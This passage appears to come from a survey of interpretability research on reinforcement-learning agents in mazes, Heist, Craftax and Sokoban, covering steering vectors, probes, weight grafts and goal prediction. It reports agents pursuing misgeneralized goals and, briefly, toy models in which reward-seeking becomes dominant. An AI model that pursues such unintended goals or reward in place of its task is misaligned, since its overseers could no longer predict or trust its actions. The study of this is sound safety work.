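Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. This is plausible, but part of the gap could arise because one large number in a channel only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces, and the later layers may respond to it less well. In either case, someone who wanted to stop the agent from seeking cheese could not rely on editing these 11 channels. A later study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose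 a target*, extended this work to Heist, a game in which the agent has to collect several objects.

### The cheese vector and the corner vector

Mini and colleagues also steered the agent by adding and subtracting whole sets of activations. Let Activ(m, c, s) be the activations at this layer for maze layout m, cheese position c and agent position s, and let s₀ be the starting square. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes:

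v_cheese = Activ(m, c, s₀) − Activ(m, no cheese, s₀)

Turner, in *Maze-solving agents* (2023), describes a second vector, for the top-right corner. Grietzer had noticed that the agent is more strongly drawn to the corner when a passage leads all the way there. Turner therefore compared the original maze m with an altered maze m′, which has such a passage:

v_corner = Activ(m′, c, s₀) − Activ(m, c, s₀)

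Mini and colleagues reverse this subtraction in their main text but use Turner's order in their appendix. The order matters because reversing it would swap the effects of adding and subtracting the vector.

To steer the agent, the researchers compute a vector once, at the starting square, and then add α times that vector to the activations h wherever the agent goes. They tested this at the decision squares of 100 mazes:

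| Vector | Subtracted (α = −1) | Added (α = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Agent much less likely to go for the cheese | No effect |
| Corner | No reduction in corner-seeking | Agent more likely to go to the corner |

Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects. Random vectors of similar size made the agent's behaviour incoherent, so the cheese vector does more than disrupt the network.

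Grietzer proposed that subtracting the cheese vector stops the network from registering cheese at a particular place. Adding the vector would then have no effect because the network has already registered the cheese. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another with cheese in the same place, and it does. It often still works if the cheese has moved by up to two squares, but usually fails if the cheese is somewhere else entirely. In many mazes, subtracting the vector has the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, but in a few it does not, so the explanation is incomplete.

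Turner had no explanation for the corner vector, and wrote "I wish I knew why." The formulas suggest at least a partial answer. When the agent is at the starting square, h is equal to Activ(m, c, s₀), and so

h − v_cheese = Activ(m, no cheese, s₀)

h + v_corner = Activ(m′, c, s₀)

Both edits that work give the network exactly the activations it would have in a different maze, either one without cheese or one with an open passage to the corner. The edits that fail push the activations in the opposite direction, where they may not correspond to any maze. One reader of Turner's post similarly suggested that the corner vector changes what the network perceives without changing its values. If the vector represents an open passage to the corner, subtracting it removes a passage that the original maze never had.

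This explains why the successful edits work at the starting square, but not why they keep working elsewhere in the maze or why the other edits do so little. The asymmetry also does not hold for every network. Turner found that adding the cheese vector to a network trained with the cheese in the top-right 6 × 6 squares made the agent seek cheese more in at least one maze.

### Why the coefficient is not a dial

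If α controlled how strongly the agent sought cheese, someone unsure of that strength could vary α from −1 to +1, treat every setting as a candidate, and look for the worst outcome. If the effect also rose steadily with α, checking the two ends might be enough.

With the cheese vector, the agent ignores the cheese at a coefficient of −1 and behaves much the same at 0 and +1. No agent in this range seeks cheese more strongly than the original, so the worst case over the range would leave out an obvious candidate.

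The corner vector's effect is even less proportional to its strength at high settings. Turner applied the vector at several strengths in the same maze. At 0.5 it had a minor effect, and at 1 it drew the agent strongly to the corner. At 10 the agent mostly behaved as it had without the vector, except in the rightmost column, where it was more likely to go up. At 20 the agent became much more likely to move down or left, away from the corner. The strongest corner-seeking occurred somewhere between 0.5 and 20, so testing only those two strengths would miss it.

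Turner describes the attraction as adjustable, recommending a coefficient of 0.5 for a little extra and 1 or 2 for more. This may be reasonable for steering over a narrow range. Mini and colleagues tried to find better values of α for both vectors, but saw no appreciable improvement over simply adding or subtracting them.

Even if edits could steer the agent perfectly, the results would describe only the edited networks. They would not show where the agent was heading before the edit, and the same is true of the imagined "coin" vector in CoinRun.

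### Testing the set "cheese or corner"

The obvious goal set for this agent has two members, reaching the cheese and reaching the top-right corner. At a decision square, the set predicts that the agent will take one of two branches and won't turn back, stay put or take a third. A planner with something fragile on either branch therefore needs to protect it, whichever goal seems more likely. The regression can estimate the probability of each branch, but it is wrong in about one maze in six, so it can't safely be used to remove either goal from the set.

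The set also has to allow for an agent that changes direction. In one maze that Mini and colleagues show, the agent goes to the cheese from nearby squares and towards the top right from squares farther away. Its actions are partly random, so it can move between the two groups of squares. Suppose there is a vase partway along each branch. If the agent pursues one goal for the whole episode and takes the shortest route, it breaks at most one vase. An agent that starts towards the corner and then turns back for the cheese could break both. A forecast that fixes the goal at the start would underestimate the worst case, even if it included both goals.

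The set does worse at predicting where the agent ends up. Mini and colleagues note that in some mazes the agent reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. The earlier blog post describes a maze in which it settles far below the top-right 5 × 5 region. The researchers had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals are "richer" than those two.

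It is hard to know how often this happens. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a follow-up study of the same network, calls it very rare, while the earlier blog post mentions several mazes. The regression recorded only whether the agent reached the cheese, so the 28.6% of mazes where it failed to do so include both those where it reached the corner and those where it stopped somewhere else. There is therefore no figure for the set's coverage.

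Even a rare failure can matter to a worst-case forecast. As with the object behind the permeable wall in CoinRun, a vase in a dead end off the routes to the cheese and the corner is safe whichever goal the agent pursues, but it breaks if the agent settles in that dead end.

One remedy would be to replace "reach the corner" with a looser goal, such as "go as far up and to the right as possible". This would explain more of the agent's behavior, including why opening a passage to the extreme corner strengthens the attraction and why the agent sometimes stops short when there is no such passage. But it makes less definite predictions. In a maze with several dead ends on the upper right, it isn't obvious which one counts as farthest, so a cautious planner would have to protect them all.

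Arriving at the set of goals in the first place is also a problem. Unlike going right in CoinRun, going to the corner did not earn full reward in training, because an agent that stopped there would often miss cheese elsewhere in the 5 × 5 region. A commenter on the earlier blog post made this point by asking what the agent is supposed to do once it reaches the region. Someone who listed only the goals that earned full reward in training would have left out the corner, which the researchers included because they had watched the agent go there.

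### The fifteen sibling networks

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, one for each n from 1 to 15, in mazes where the cheese was somewhere in the top-right n × n squares. The network described so far is the one with n = 5.

Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for n = 3 to n = 15, with about 550 mazes for each network. In all 13 networks, the agent was less likely to reach cheese that was farther from the corner or more steps from the decision square. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square was less consistent. It was absent in three networks and reversed in one, which is another reason to doubt that visual closeness matters independently.

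Subtracting the cheese vector also works in other networks. Before testing it, Turner gave an 80% probability that it would clearly work in at least seven of the other 14. There was nothing to test in the n = 1 network, because that agent never goes out of its way for cheese. Subtracting the vector worked in the remaining 13, although the result was ambiguous for n = 2 and less clean for n = 14. Turner judged the results from plots of the agents' action probabilities.

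The sibling networks show that the mixture of cheese-seeking and corner-seeking is not an accident of one training run, and that a goal set for one network may be wrong for another that is almost identical. The n = 1 network has the same design and earned the same reward for reaching cheese, but "corner" alone describes it better than "cheese or corner". Applying its goal set to the n = 5 network would leave out cheese, which that agent reaches in most test mazes.

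### Several goals or a bundle of heuristics

Mini and colleagues think the agent has several goals, each more active in some situations than in others. This fits Turner's "shard theory", which holds that training produces a collection of such goals, each built from smaller circuits, instead of a single objective. Alternatively, the network may contain many simple rules about which way to move. "Go to the corner" would then describe where those rules tend to lead, and need not correspond to anything inside the network.

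The best evidence for this alternative comes from *Localizing goal misgeneralization*, which examines the last convolutional layer, much closer to the choice of action. The study started with two mazes that differ by a single wall. The way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 had a much higher total activation when the way was up, and channel 73 did the same for right.

The study then looked at decision squares where the total activation of channel 121 was above 30. When the cheese was in the training region, the agent went up almost every time, and up was nearly always the way to the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up in 95% of mazes, but up was the way to the cheese in only 39% and the way to the corner in most of the others.

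To check that the channel influences the agent, the study set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful. The agent, which was trained to find the cheese, found it in 52% of these mazes, compared with 40% with the channel intact. The study suggests that many such components each push for a particular action and that the final layers add up the pushes, so the agent goes to the cheese if the pushes towards it are stronger and to the corner otherwise.

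A reader of the study pointed out that this is close to shard theory, in which several circuits also contribute to each decision. The two accounts may partly be the same idea at different levels of detail, but they have different implications for someone drawing up a goal set. If the corner is a goal, it can be listed as a destination, and the planner can work out the route. If the pull toward the corner is the sum of many upward and rightward pushes, the agent could end up wherever those pushes balance, such as a dead end that no list of destinations would include.

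Changing one activation in channel 55 can send the agent to many different places, and the rest of the network then finds a route. A collection of fixed directional habits could hardly do this, so "reach the cheese" looks like a real, if unreliable, goal with a target that researchers can move. Nobody has found a similar target for the corner, and the late channels and the agent's habit of stopping short make "go up and right" look more like a tendency.

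A maze with loops would better test whether the agent has the corner as its goal. The mazes used so far have only one route to any square, so the experiments cannot show whether the agent would take another route to the corner if the first were blocked. An agent with that goal should go around the obstacle, while one that merely tends to move up and right might stop there, and a planner would then need to protect whatever was at that spot.

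## Agents with several goals: Heist and Craftax

The maze agent had at most two places to go. Heist, a game in which an agent collects keys to reach a gem, can have four targets that the agent must reach in a fixed order. It collects the blue, green and red keys in turn, opening the matching lock with each, and then goes to the gem. The Heist study, a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, trained a network with 5 convolutional layers, compared with the maze agent's 15, and this network mastered the game.

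To test how the agent chooses between targets, the study used a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, so the agent could walk straight to the gem. The agent took the blue key first about 93% of the time, even though keys were useless in this maze. It had therefore learned to collect keys whether or not they helped, much like the mouse in Keys and Chests that gathers more keys than it needs.

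### One set of channels for four objects

Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that followed the cheese. In Heist, the study found the same channels at work for all four objects, rather than a separate group for each. The agent moved through a T-shaped maze once, and at every step the study computed the activations four times, each time with a different object at the end of the passage. A channel's average activation rose and fell in nearly the same way for every object, but at a different level. The correlation between these curves averaged 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the later layer conv4a.

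The study concludes that the activation level encodes the target. But each of these mazes contained a single object, so the level might only encode which object is on the screen.

Some channels have strongly negative activations along the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around it jump to nearly zero. In one channel, the average activation went from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end.

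The study tested whether these negative regions matter by holding the activations at zero over three arms of the cross-shaped maze. The agent always went to the fourth arm, although nothing blocked the other three. When the objects were shuffled, it still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect, and leaving out just one of the 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

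The study describes the negative activations both as marking places to visit and as suppressing objectives until later. The clamping result fits the first description better, because lifting a suppression should have drawn the agent into the zeroed arms. Setting everything in a region to zero may instead stop the network from detecting what is there, as subtracting the cheese vector seemed to do. Either way, the edit controls where the agent goes but doesn't identify its goal.

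### Redirecting the agent with a constant

If the level of activation matters, adding the same number to every activation in a layer might change the target. It did, and the agent could still find its way around:

| Layer | Number added | Object collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
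| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |

The study's explanation is that activations are mostly negative early in an episode and rise as the agent collects things. Adding 4.8 makes the start look like a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. On this account, the agent keeps the same order of priorities but acts as if it were further along.

The four targets do not lie in order along a scale, so it is hard to predict which number will produce which target. If they were in order, increasing a positive number would send the agent to the red key and finally to the gem. In conv4a, a negative number sent the agent to the red key, and the study has no explanation for this. No number in that layer produced the gem more than 3% of the time. The gem was easiest to reach from the first layer, conv1a, at 50%.

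The study also edited single channels at single locations. Different values in the same channel drew the agent to different objects, which again suggests that the activation level matters. However, most of the successful values lay beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so the network almost never produces them on its own. These edits show how the later layers would respond to extreme inputs. Zero is well within the normal range, so the clamping test is better evidence of how the network ordinarily works.

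The study used sparse autoencoders to check whether each channel merely mixes separate features, one for each object. These autoencoders re-express a layer's activations as a larger number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Individual features still redirected the agent to several different objects, depending on the feature's activation level, so the sharing does not seem to be an artifact of looking at channels.

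### What 99.3% accuracy measures

Linear probes gave the study's most impressive numbers. One set of probes predicted which object the agent had to collect next, and another predicted which way it would move:

| Prediction | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next object | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

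On the study's interpretation, the convolutional layers identify the target, and the fully connected layers (fc1 to fc3) then turn it into a direction. The direction results support this only weakly, because direction can be decoded about as accurately from conv3a, a convolutional layer, as from fc1.

A more serious problem with the figures for the next object is that a probe could predict it even if no part of the network represented a target. In an ordinary level, the next object is the first one in the fixed order that the agent has not yet collected, so the probe would only need information about which keys are left. The low score in conv1a suggests that the network's processing makes this information easier to read, but not that the information is a goal.

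In about 7% of runs in the unlocked maze, the agent does not take the blue key first. If a probe predicted the object the agent went to in those runs, that would be evidence that it decodes a target, whereas if it still predicted the blue key, it would be decoding which objects remain.

The goal set "blue key, green key, red key or gem" is sound for the agent's next stop in an ordinary level, but that list comes from the rules of the game, and decoding adds nothing to it. The probe also can't reveal that the list is too short, because it always outputs one of the four labels, even if the agent is heading for none of them. Runs in which the agent collected nothing became more common as the added constants became more extreme.

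The set of four goals is also misleading over a whole episode, because the agent pursues the goals one after another. Suppose each arm of the unlocked maze contains a vase. A forecaster who assumes that the agent has only one of the four goals will expect one broken vase, but an agent that follows its usual order will break all four. The set should instead contain the 24 possible orders of the goals, which are few enough to check and include the usual one.

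Probes are much less accurate when a fixed order does not determine the label. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a transformer on records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world, without subgoal labels. Probes predicted the current subgoal about 30% of the time from the early layers and about 50% from deeper ones. The network and task differ from Heist in many other ways, so the lack of a fixed order may not explain the whole gap. Even with the deeper layers, a set containing only the probe's best guess would omit the correct subgoal about half the time.

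### Accurate probes in Craftax

Craftax is a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and it earns a reward the first time it completes each achievement on a long list. Many achievements have prerequisites. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. Craftax therefore looks like a good place to find an agent that keeps track of its current goal.

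*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* looked for such a record in the hope of retargeting the agent, as Wentworth had proposed. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights that could draw on past observations, trained for a billion steps. The study fitted linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with.

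The probes were accurate, but so were probes fitted to the raw observation rather than the network's activations. An agent's surroundings and inventory often make its next move obvious. If it stands beside a tree and has no wood, it will probably gather wood. The probes' accuracy therefore reflected how predictable the game is more than what the network had encoded.

The comparison is too weak to support the study's inference that the agent does not represent these goals explicitly. The cheese is also visible in the maze picture, yet editing the activations that track it still changes where the mouse goes. The Craftax comparison does suggest that the agent carries no easily readable commitment from earlier in the episode, such as a decision to collect coal for torches. Such a commitment could have come from past observations, and it would have given the probes on the activations an advantage.

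The study then used the directions learned by the probes as steering vectors, but the agent did not switch to other goals. The agent may have no stored current goal for the vectors to overwrite. Alternatively, the probes may have learned something that correlates with the goal instead of the goal itself. For example, a probe for "will gather wood next" may have learned a direction that mostly represents a nearby tree, and adding that direction to the activations is unlikely to give the agent the goal of gathering wood. The failed edits are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

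### Grafting weights

The same study had more success with the weights. It retrained copies of the agent, each with one of twelve new rewards. Four rewards were for killing a particular creature, such as a cow or a zombie, four for gathering a material, two for making torches or arrows, and two for placing stone on water or lava. The retraining took 50 million steps, a twentieth of the original training, and penalized changes to the weights so that most would stay close to their old values.

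The study then ranked the weights by how much they had changed and copied only the most-changed ones into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new reward.

When the retraining was repeated five times for the same reward, many of the same weights changed most each time, whereas chance would have produced almost no overlap. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons. Grafting in the weights for two rewards at once usually produced an agent that pursued both.

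The study calls its results "inconclusive" on whether it found where the agent keeps its goals. The grafted weights might evaluate actions by how well they serve a goal, or they might strengthen existing habits, such as walking up to coal and mining it. The study leans towards the second explanation and calls these habits reflexes tied to particular goals. It found no common slot into which one could write an arbitrary target. Shah had expected none in networks tuned closely to their training.

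The small number of weights is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty favoured concentrated changes during retraining, and reinforcement learning may produce simple updates anyway. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that a single dominant pattern in the weight update recovered over 99% of the improvement in language models' reasoning. Unlike a sparse graft, that pattern can involve every weight, and it concerns a skill rather than a goal. But it shows that a compact update can change behaviour a great deal without storing goals.

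Each graft came from an agent that had already been retrained to hunt cows or make torches, so it shows only what the original agent could easily become. This still matters to a planner, because if changing 500 weights can redirect an agent, a set of goals drawn up for it may be out of date after a little more training.

### An empty readout

Even if probing the Craftax agent had revealed nothing about its current goal beyond what the observation already showed, that would not have meant the agent had no goals to worry about. The agent would still have gathered, crafted and fought just as competently. Its goals might have been spread over thousands of reflexes, or encoded in its activations in a form that linear probes cannot read, and a planner would have to prepare for the same behaviour in either case.

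Heist provides a small example of a misleading null result. The whole-layer probe on conv1a correctly predicted the next object only 20% of the time. Yet individual channels in that layer detected particular objects with over 90% accuracy: five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. The whole-layer probe had access to all of those channels, so its failure can't mean that the layer held no relevant information.

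In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built a survival game, ForageWorld, on top of Craftax. The agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators in an arena much larger than it can see at once. A linear decoder applied to the 512 numbers in the network's memory could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance.

However, they had trained this agent to report its own position as well as to earn reward. When they removed the position objective, decoding fell to chance, and the agent performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones. So an agent could forage well in a small arena even though the same kind of decoder found no usable record of where it was or where it was going. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the network does not encode the agent's position without the extra objective. If so, the decoder's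 null result is correct about position, but it would still be a mistake to conclude that the agent isn't seeking food.

They learned more about the agent's goals by analysing its behaviour. They used its history with each food patch to predict which one it would return to. It favoured patches where it had seen more cows, eaten less often and been more recently, and avoided those where it had met more predators. Because the agent trades food off against safety, a list of its possible goals would need to include weighted mixtures of the two as well as each one separately.

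### Predicting goals from training history

An agent's training history can also suggest candidate goals. In CoinRun and the cheese maze, researchers could explain afterwards why training had allowed the agent to learn the wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tries to predict such goals from the training history alone, without examining the network's internals.

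The agents were trained to find an object in small mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, giving 12 possible goals. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession, with 3 million steps per goal, for a total of 108 agents. Training more agents with a second, worthless object in some of the mazes brought the total to 298.

Each test maze contained two objects, and some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained to seek. Brown and Young ran every agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded how often it reached one object first, the other first, or neither within 200 steps.

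The agents were largely consistent in these tests, although nothing in their training required it. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict which object in a pair the agent would choose more often. They were right for 89.73% of the pairs they had held back.

The choices depended on training in several ways:

- Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red things. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.
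- Old goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still sought blue things and diamonds.
- A feature shared by both goals grew stronger and held back the new one. An agent that already sought red things learned to value crosses much less from a red cross than a fresh agent did.
- The order of training made a large difference when the two goals shared a feature, but not otherwise.

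### How the prediction works

Brown and Young's method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a list of ten numbers, w. An object's features φ are a list of ones and zeros recording its colour and shape, and its value is v = φ · Sw. The matrix S is the same for all agents. It determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. When an agent faces objects a and b, the predicted probability that it reaches a first is

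P(a) = exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. To predict an agent's choices, they simulate its training on these ten numbers instead of on the network. If a stage has a single object with features φ and runs until the numbers settle, it changes w to

w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The constant τ limits how effectively the simulated agent pursues its goal. Training raises the goal's value to 1/τ and then stops, dividing the increase among features according to S. This explains two of the findings. If red already has a high value, the value of a red cross is already close to 1/τ, so training adds little value to the cross shape. Nothing in a later stage specifically lowers the value of an earlier goal with different features, so that value tends to persist.

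With the fitted τ of 0.698, a goal's value settles at about 1.43, so the agent should reach the goal about 81% of the time when it is the only object. If all values start at zero, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the goal's value and a red ring about 25%. Faced with those two objects, the agent should go to the blue cross about 50% of the time, to the red ring about 29% and to neither about 21%.

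### How accurate the prediction is

In 87.71% of cases, not counting near-ties, the method correctly predicts which object an agent will choose more often. The figure is 79.03% if runs that reached neither object are excluded. Both figures come from the data Brown and Young used to fit S and τ. For agents held out of the fitting, they report a mismatch of 0.1532 between predicted and observed frequencies (lower is better), barely above the 0.1513 for the full data. Treating all outcomes as equally likely gives 0.3679, and fitting a separate score for every object to each agent's actual choices gives 0.0921.

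The method also works for kinds of training it was not fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training goal, the mismatch for agents with two was 0.1851, about half that of a uniform guess. A version that used only the most recent goal did considerably worse than the full method in every test. A version given both goals but not their order did almost as well on the full data, so order has a real effect but explains little of the overall variation.

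This is a good reason to include in a goal set every goal the agent has ever trained on, along with objects that resemble those goals. It also helps with the missing payoff scale, because the predicted values share a unit (derived from how often the agent chooses one object over another) and a natural zero (the value of going to neither). That scale depends on the formula for P(a) being right, and the 89.73% result is decent evidence that something close to it holds in these mazes.

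Ruling goals out is harder. The error rate of about one in eight, or one in five on the stricter comparison, is similar to that of the regression for the cheese maze, so a low predicted value is not a safe reason to drop a candidate. The tests also could only reveal goals that consist of objects. An agent drawn to the top-right corner would have looked like one that often reached neither object, or one with an odd preference for whatever lay on the way. Brown and Young could also estimate S from hundreds of agents with the same design. Someone with one large network and no others of the same design would have to get those numbers from elsewhere.

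### Identical training, different goals

Even a complete record of rewards may not be enough to tell which motivation an agent has. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a simulated agent with three possible motivations. With one, the agent usually fails the training task. With the other two, it succeeds equally often in training, but only one of them leads it to keep doing the task in new situations.

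Training increases a motivation in proportion to how much better than average it performs and how often the agent already acts on it. Suppose the agent initially acts on the two successful motivations 30% and 10% of the time. Both have the same advantage, but training increases the first three times as much, so its lead grows. If the starting percentages are reversed, the second comes to dominate. The two runs have identical reward curves, and the resulting agents behave differently only in new situations.

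Random sampling makes this worse. In related simulations with two equally rewarded actions, the agent often started out equally likely to take either and ended up taking mostly one, depending on which it happened to try in the first few steps. Geodesic presents these simulations as toy models, not as evidence about language models. But they show why a set based on training history should keep both motivations unless someone knows where the agent started.

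Training history can also suggest a goal that is not tied to any particular task. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training favours an agent that reasons about how to get reward over one that performs well without doing so. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it was rare at the start. If this holds for real networks, it counts against Turner's prediction for agents with very diverse training, and "get reward" belongs in their goal sets. Brown and Young's ten colours and shapes could not represent that goal, however well the method predicted choices between them.

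## Plans read from a Sokoban agent

Brown and Young could predict which object an agent would choose, but not how it would get there. By contrast, researchers studying an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban can read its planned routes dozens of moves ahead and can often change them, but they have not tested what goal the routes serve.

### An agent with no model of the game

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor squares, with a playable area of 8 × 8. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. In the version used in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the agent earned 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for filling all four. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 at every step.

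Agents that play such games well often have a world model, which predicts what each action would do, and a search procedure that uses it to compare sequences of actions. The DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has neither built in. It has a general-purpose memory and is trained with reinforcement learning. Even so, it plays Sokoban about as well as, or better than, MuZero, an agent with a learned world model. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that making the DRC stand still for six steps at the start of each level raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points.

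The most studied version has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move, with each run called a "tick". Each layer's memory is a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The agent that Bush and colleagues examined solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen in training.

### Arrows on squares

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might store its plan as a kind of map. They gave every square two labels. One is the direction the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, and the other is the direction it will next push a box off the square. Either label can be "never". The labels depend on what the agent went on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode had ended.

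The probes were very small. Each received the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and chose among the five possible labels. Bush and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines precision P (the share of squares given a label that deserve it) with recall R (the share of squares deserving a label that get it):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw observation. These are the ranges over the four directions:

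| What the probe received | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the observation | 0–0.23 | 0–0.31 |
| A 3 × 3 patch of the observation | 0.33–0.35 | 0.40–0.42 |
| One square of the layer 2 memory | 0.82–0.83 | 0.91–0.93 |

Probes on the observation did as well as probes on the network's activations in Craftax, but far worse in Sokoban. The whole Sokoban level is visible, so a complex enough probe could solve it from the observation alone. But a linear probe that receives 32 numbers from one square can't do this, so the network must already have done most of the computation needed to find a solution.

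Bush and colleagues also checked whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves. Probes trained to predict its action one to ten steps ahead were only slightly better than the same probes trained on the observation. The plan therefore seems to be a map with arrows on it. If arrows lead away from two boxes, the map doesn't show which box the agent will push first.

The researchers read the map at every tick and watched it develop. Chains of arrows, often several at a time, grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. In some levels, the first chain ran through a corridor where the agent could not have got behind the box to push it, and a longer route soon replaced that chain. In others, two boxes first had the same target, and then one was reassigned.

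These examples come from handmade levels chosen to be easy to read, so they don't show how often the agent corrects itself. A behavioural test gives firmer support. In each level, a box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it onto the target immediately sealed off another box and target at the far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but had to wait three extra steps to solve at least half when it was 14 squares long, as one would expect if a chain of arrows had to grow back from the far end before the agent moved.

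### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent follows these arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. In some levels the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in others it had to push a box to a target. It normally took the short route.

The researchers steered the agent with vectors from the fitted probes. They added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

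| Edited layer | Agent took the long path | Box took the long path |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Layer 3, random vectors | 27.8% | 4.1% |

As a check, random vectors diverted the agent's path in over a quarter of the levels, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough. They rarely diverted a box, so the 80.6% success rate for boxes, though lower, is arguably more impressive. Accuracy and influence again differed, since the most accurate box probe was in layer 2 but edits to layer 3 worked better.

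In a harder test, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used difficult standard levels and tried to change the direction of a push at any point in the plan. A specific alternative direction worked 49.3% of the time, and at least one of the three alternatives worked 82.5% of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have jammed a box against a wall. For the agent's own steps, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

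When the researchers forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. The edits changed the route but did not remove whatever makes the network look for good routes.

### Named channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network from the 2024 study and found that they could read its plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory, 32 in each layer. In many channels, a strong activation at a square means the agent will push a box from that square in one particular direction.

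| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Box movement in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement in one direction | 10 |
| Movement in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label found | 21 |

The 59 channels in the top three rows are the path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push one box rightward across a square now and another downward across it later without mixing up the two pushes.

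To check this classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, then let the network recompute those channels from what it could currently see. This cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6% when applied to the path channels and by 10.5% when applied to the other 37 channels. Group size explains only part of the gap, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

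The 21 unlabelled channels are among those 37, so their stored contents can't matter much to success on ordinary levels. They may still matter through their processing of the current observation, which the test left intact. The test would also have missed channels that affect the agent's route but not whether it solves the level, and channels that matter only in levels unlike these. Having 21 channels with no known function is a substantial gap for someone who wants to exclude every goal but one.

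Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the channels directly to change the agent's next action. Editing the box and agent channels together worked in 88.1% of cases, compared with 86.3% for box channels alone and 53.2% for agent channels alone. The agent-channel figure is lower partly because those channels have an effect only when the agent isn't pushing a box. All three figures were higher than those for the earlier probes, which had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. The highest score, 99.7%, came from editing four channels that pass the chosen action to the network's output, but this shows little about planning because it is close to editing the action itself.

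### How a route grows and dies back

Because single channels hold the arrows, the researchers could see how the plan develops by looking at the weights that connect the channels. The network first activates path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent, forming short path segments. It then extends these segments with its convolutional filters, or kernels. For an arrow pointing right, a forward kernel strengthens "right" on the next square, and a backward kernel strengthens it on the previous one. Other kernels turn corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, but their weights are smaller, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it.

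Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The same kernels carry these values back along the chain, cancelling its arrows one after another, until a different branch becomes the strongest. To test this, the researchers found moments when part of a plan was collapsing next to a negative value and made that value positive. This stopped the collapse in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

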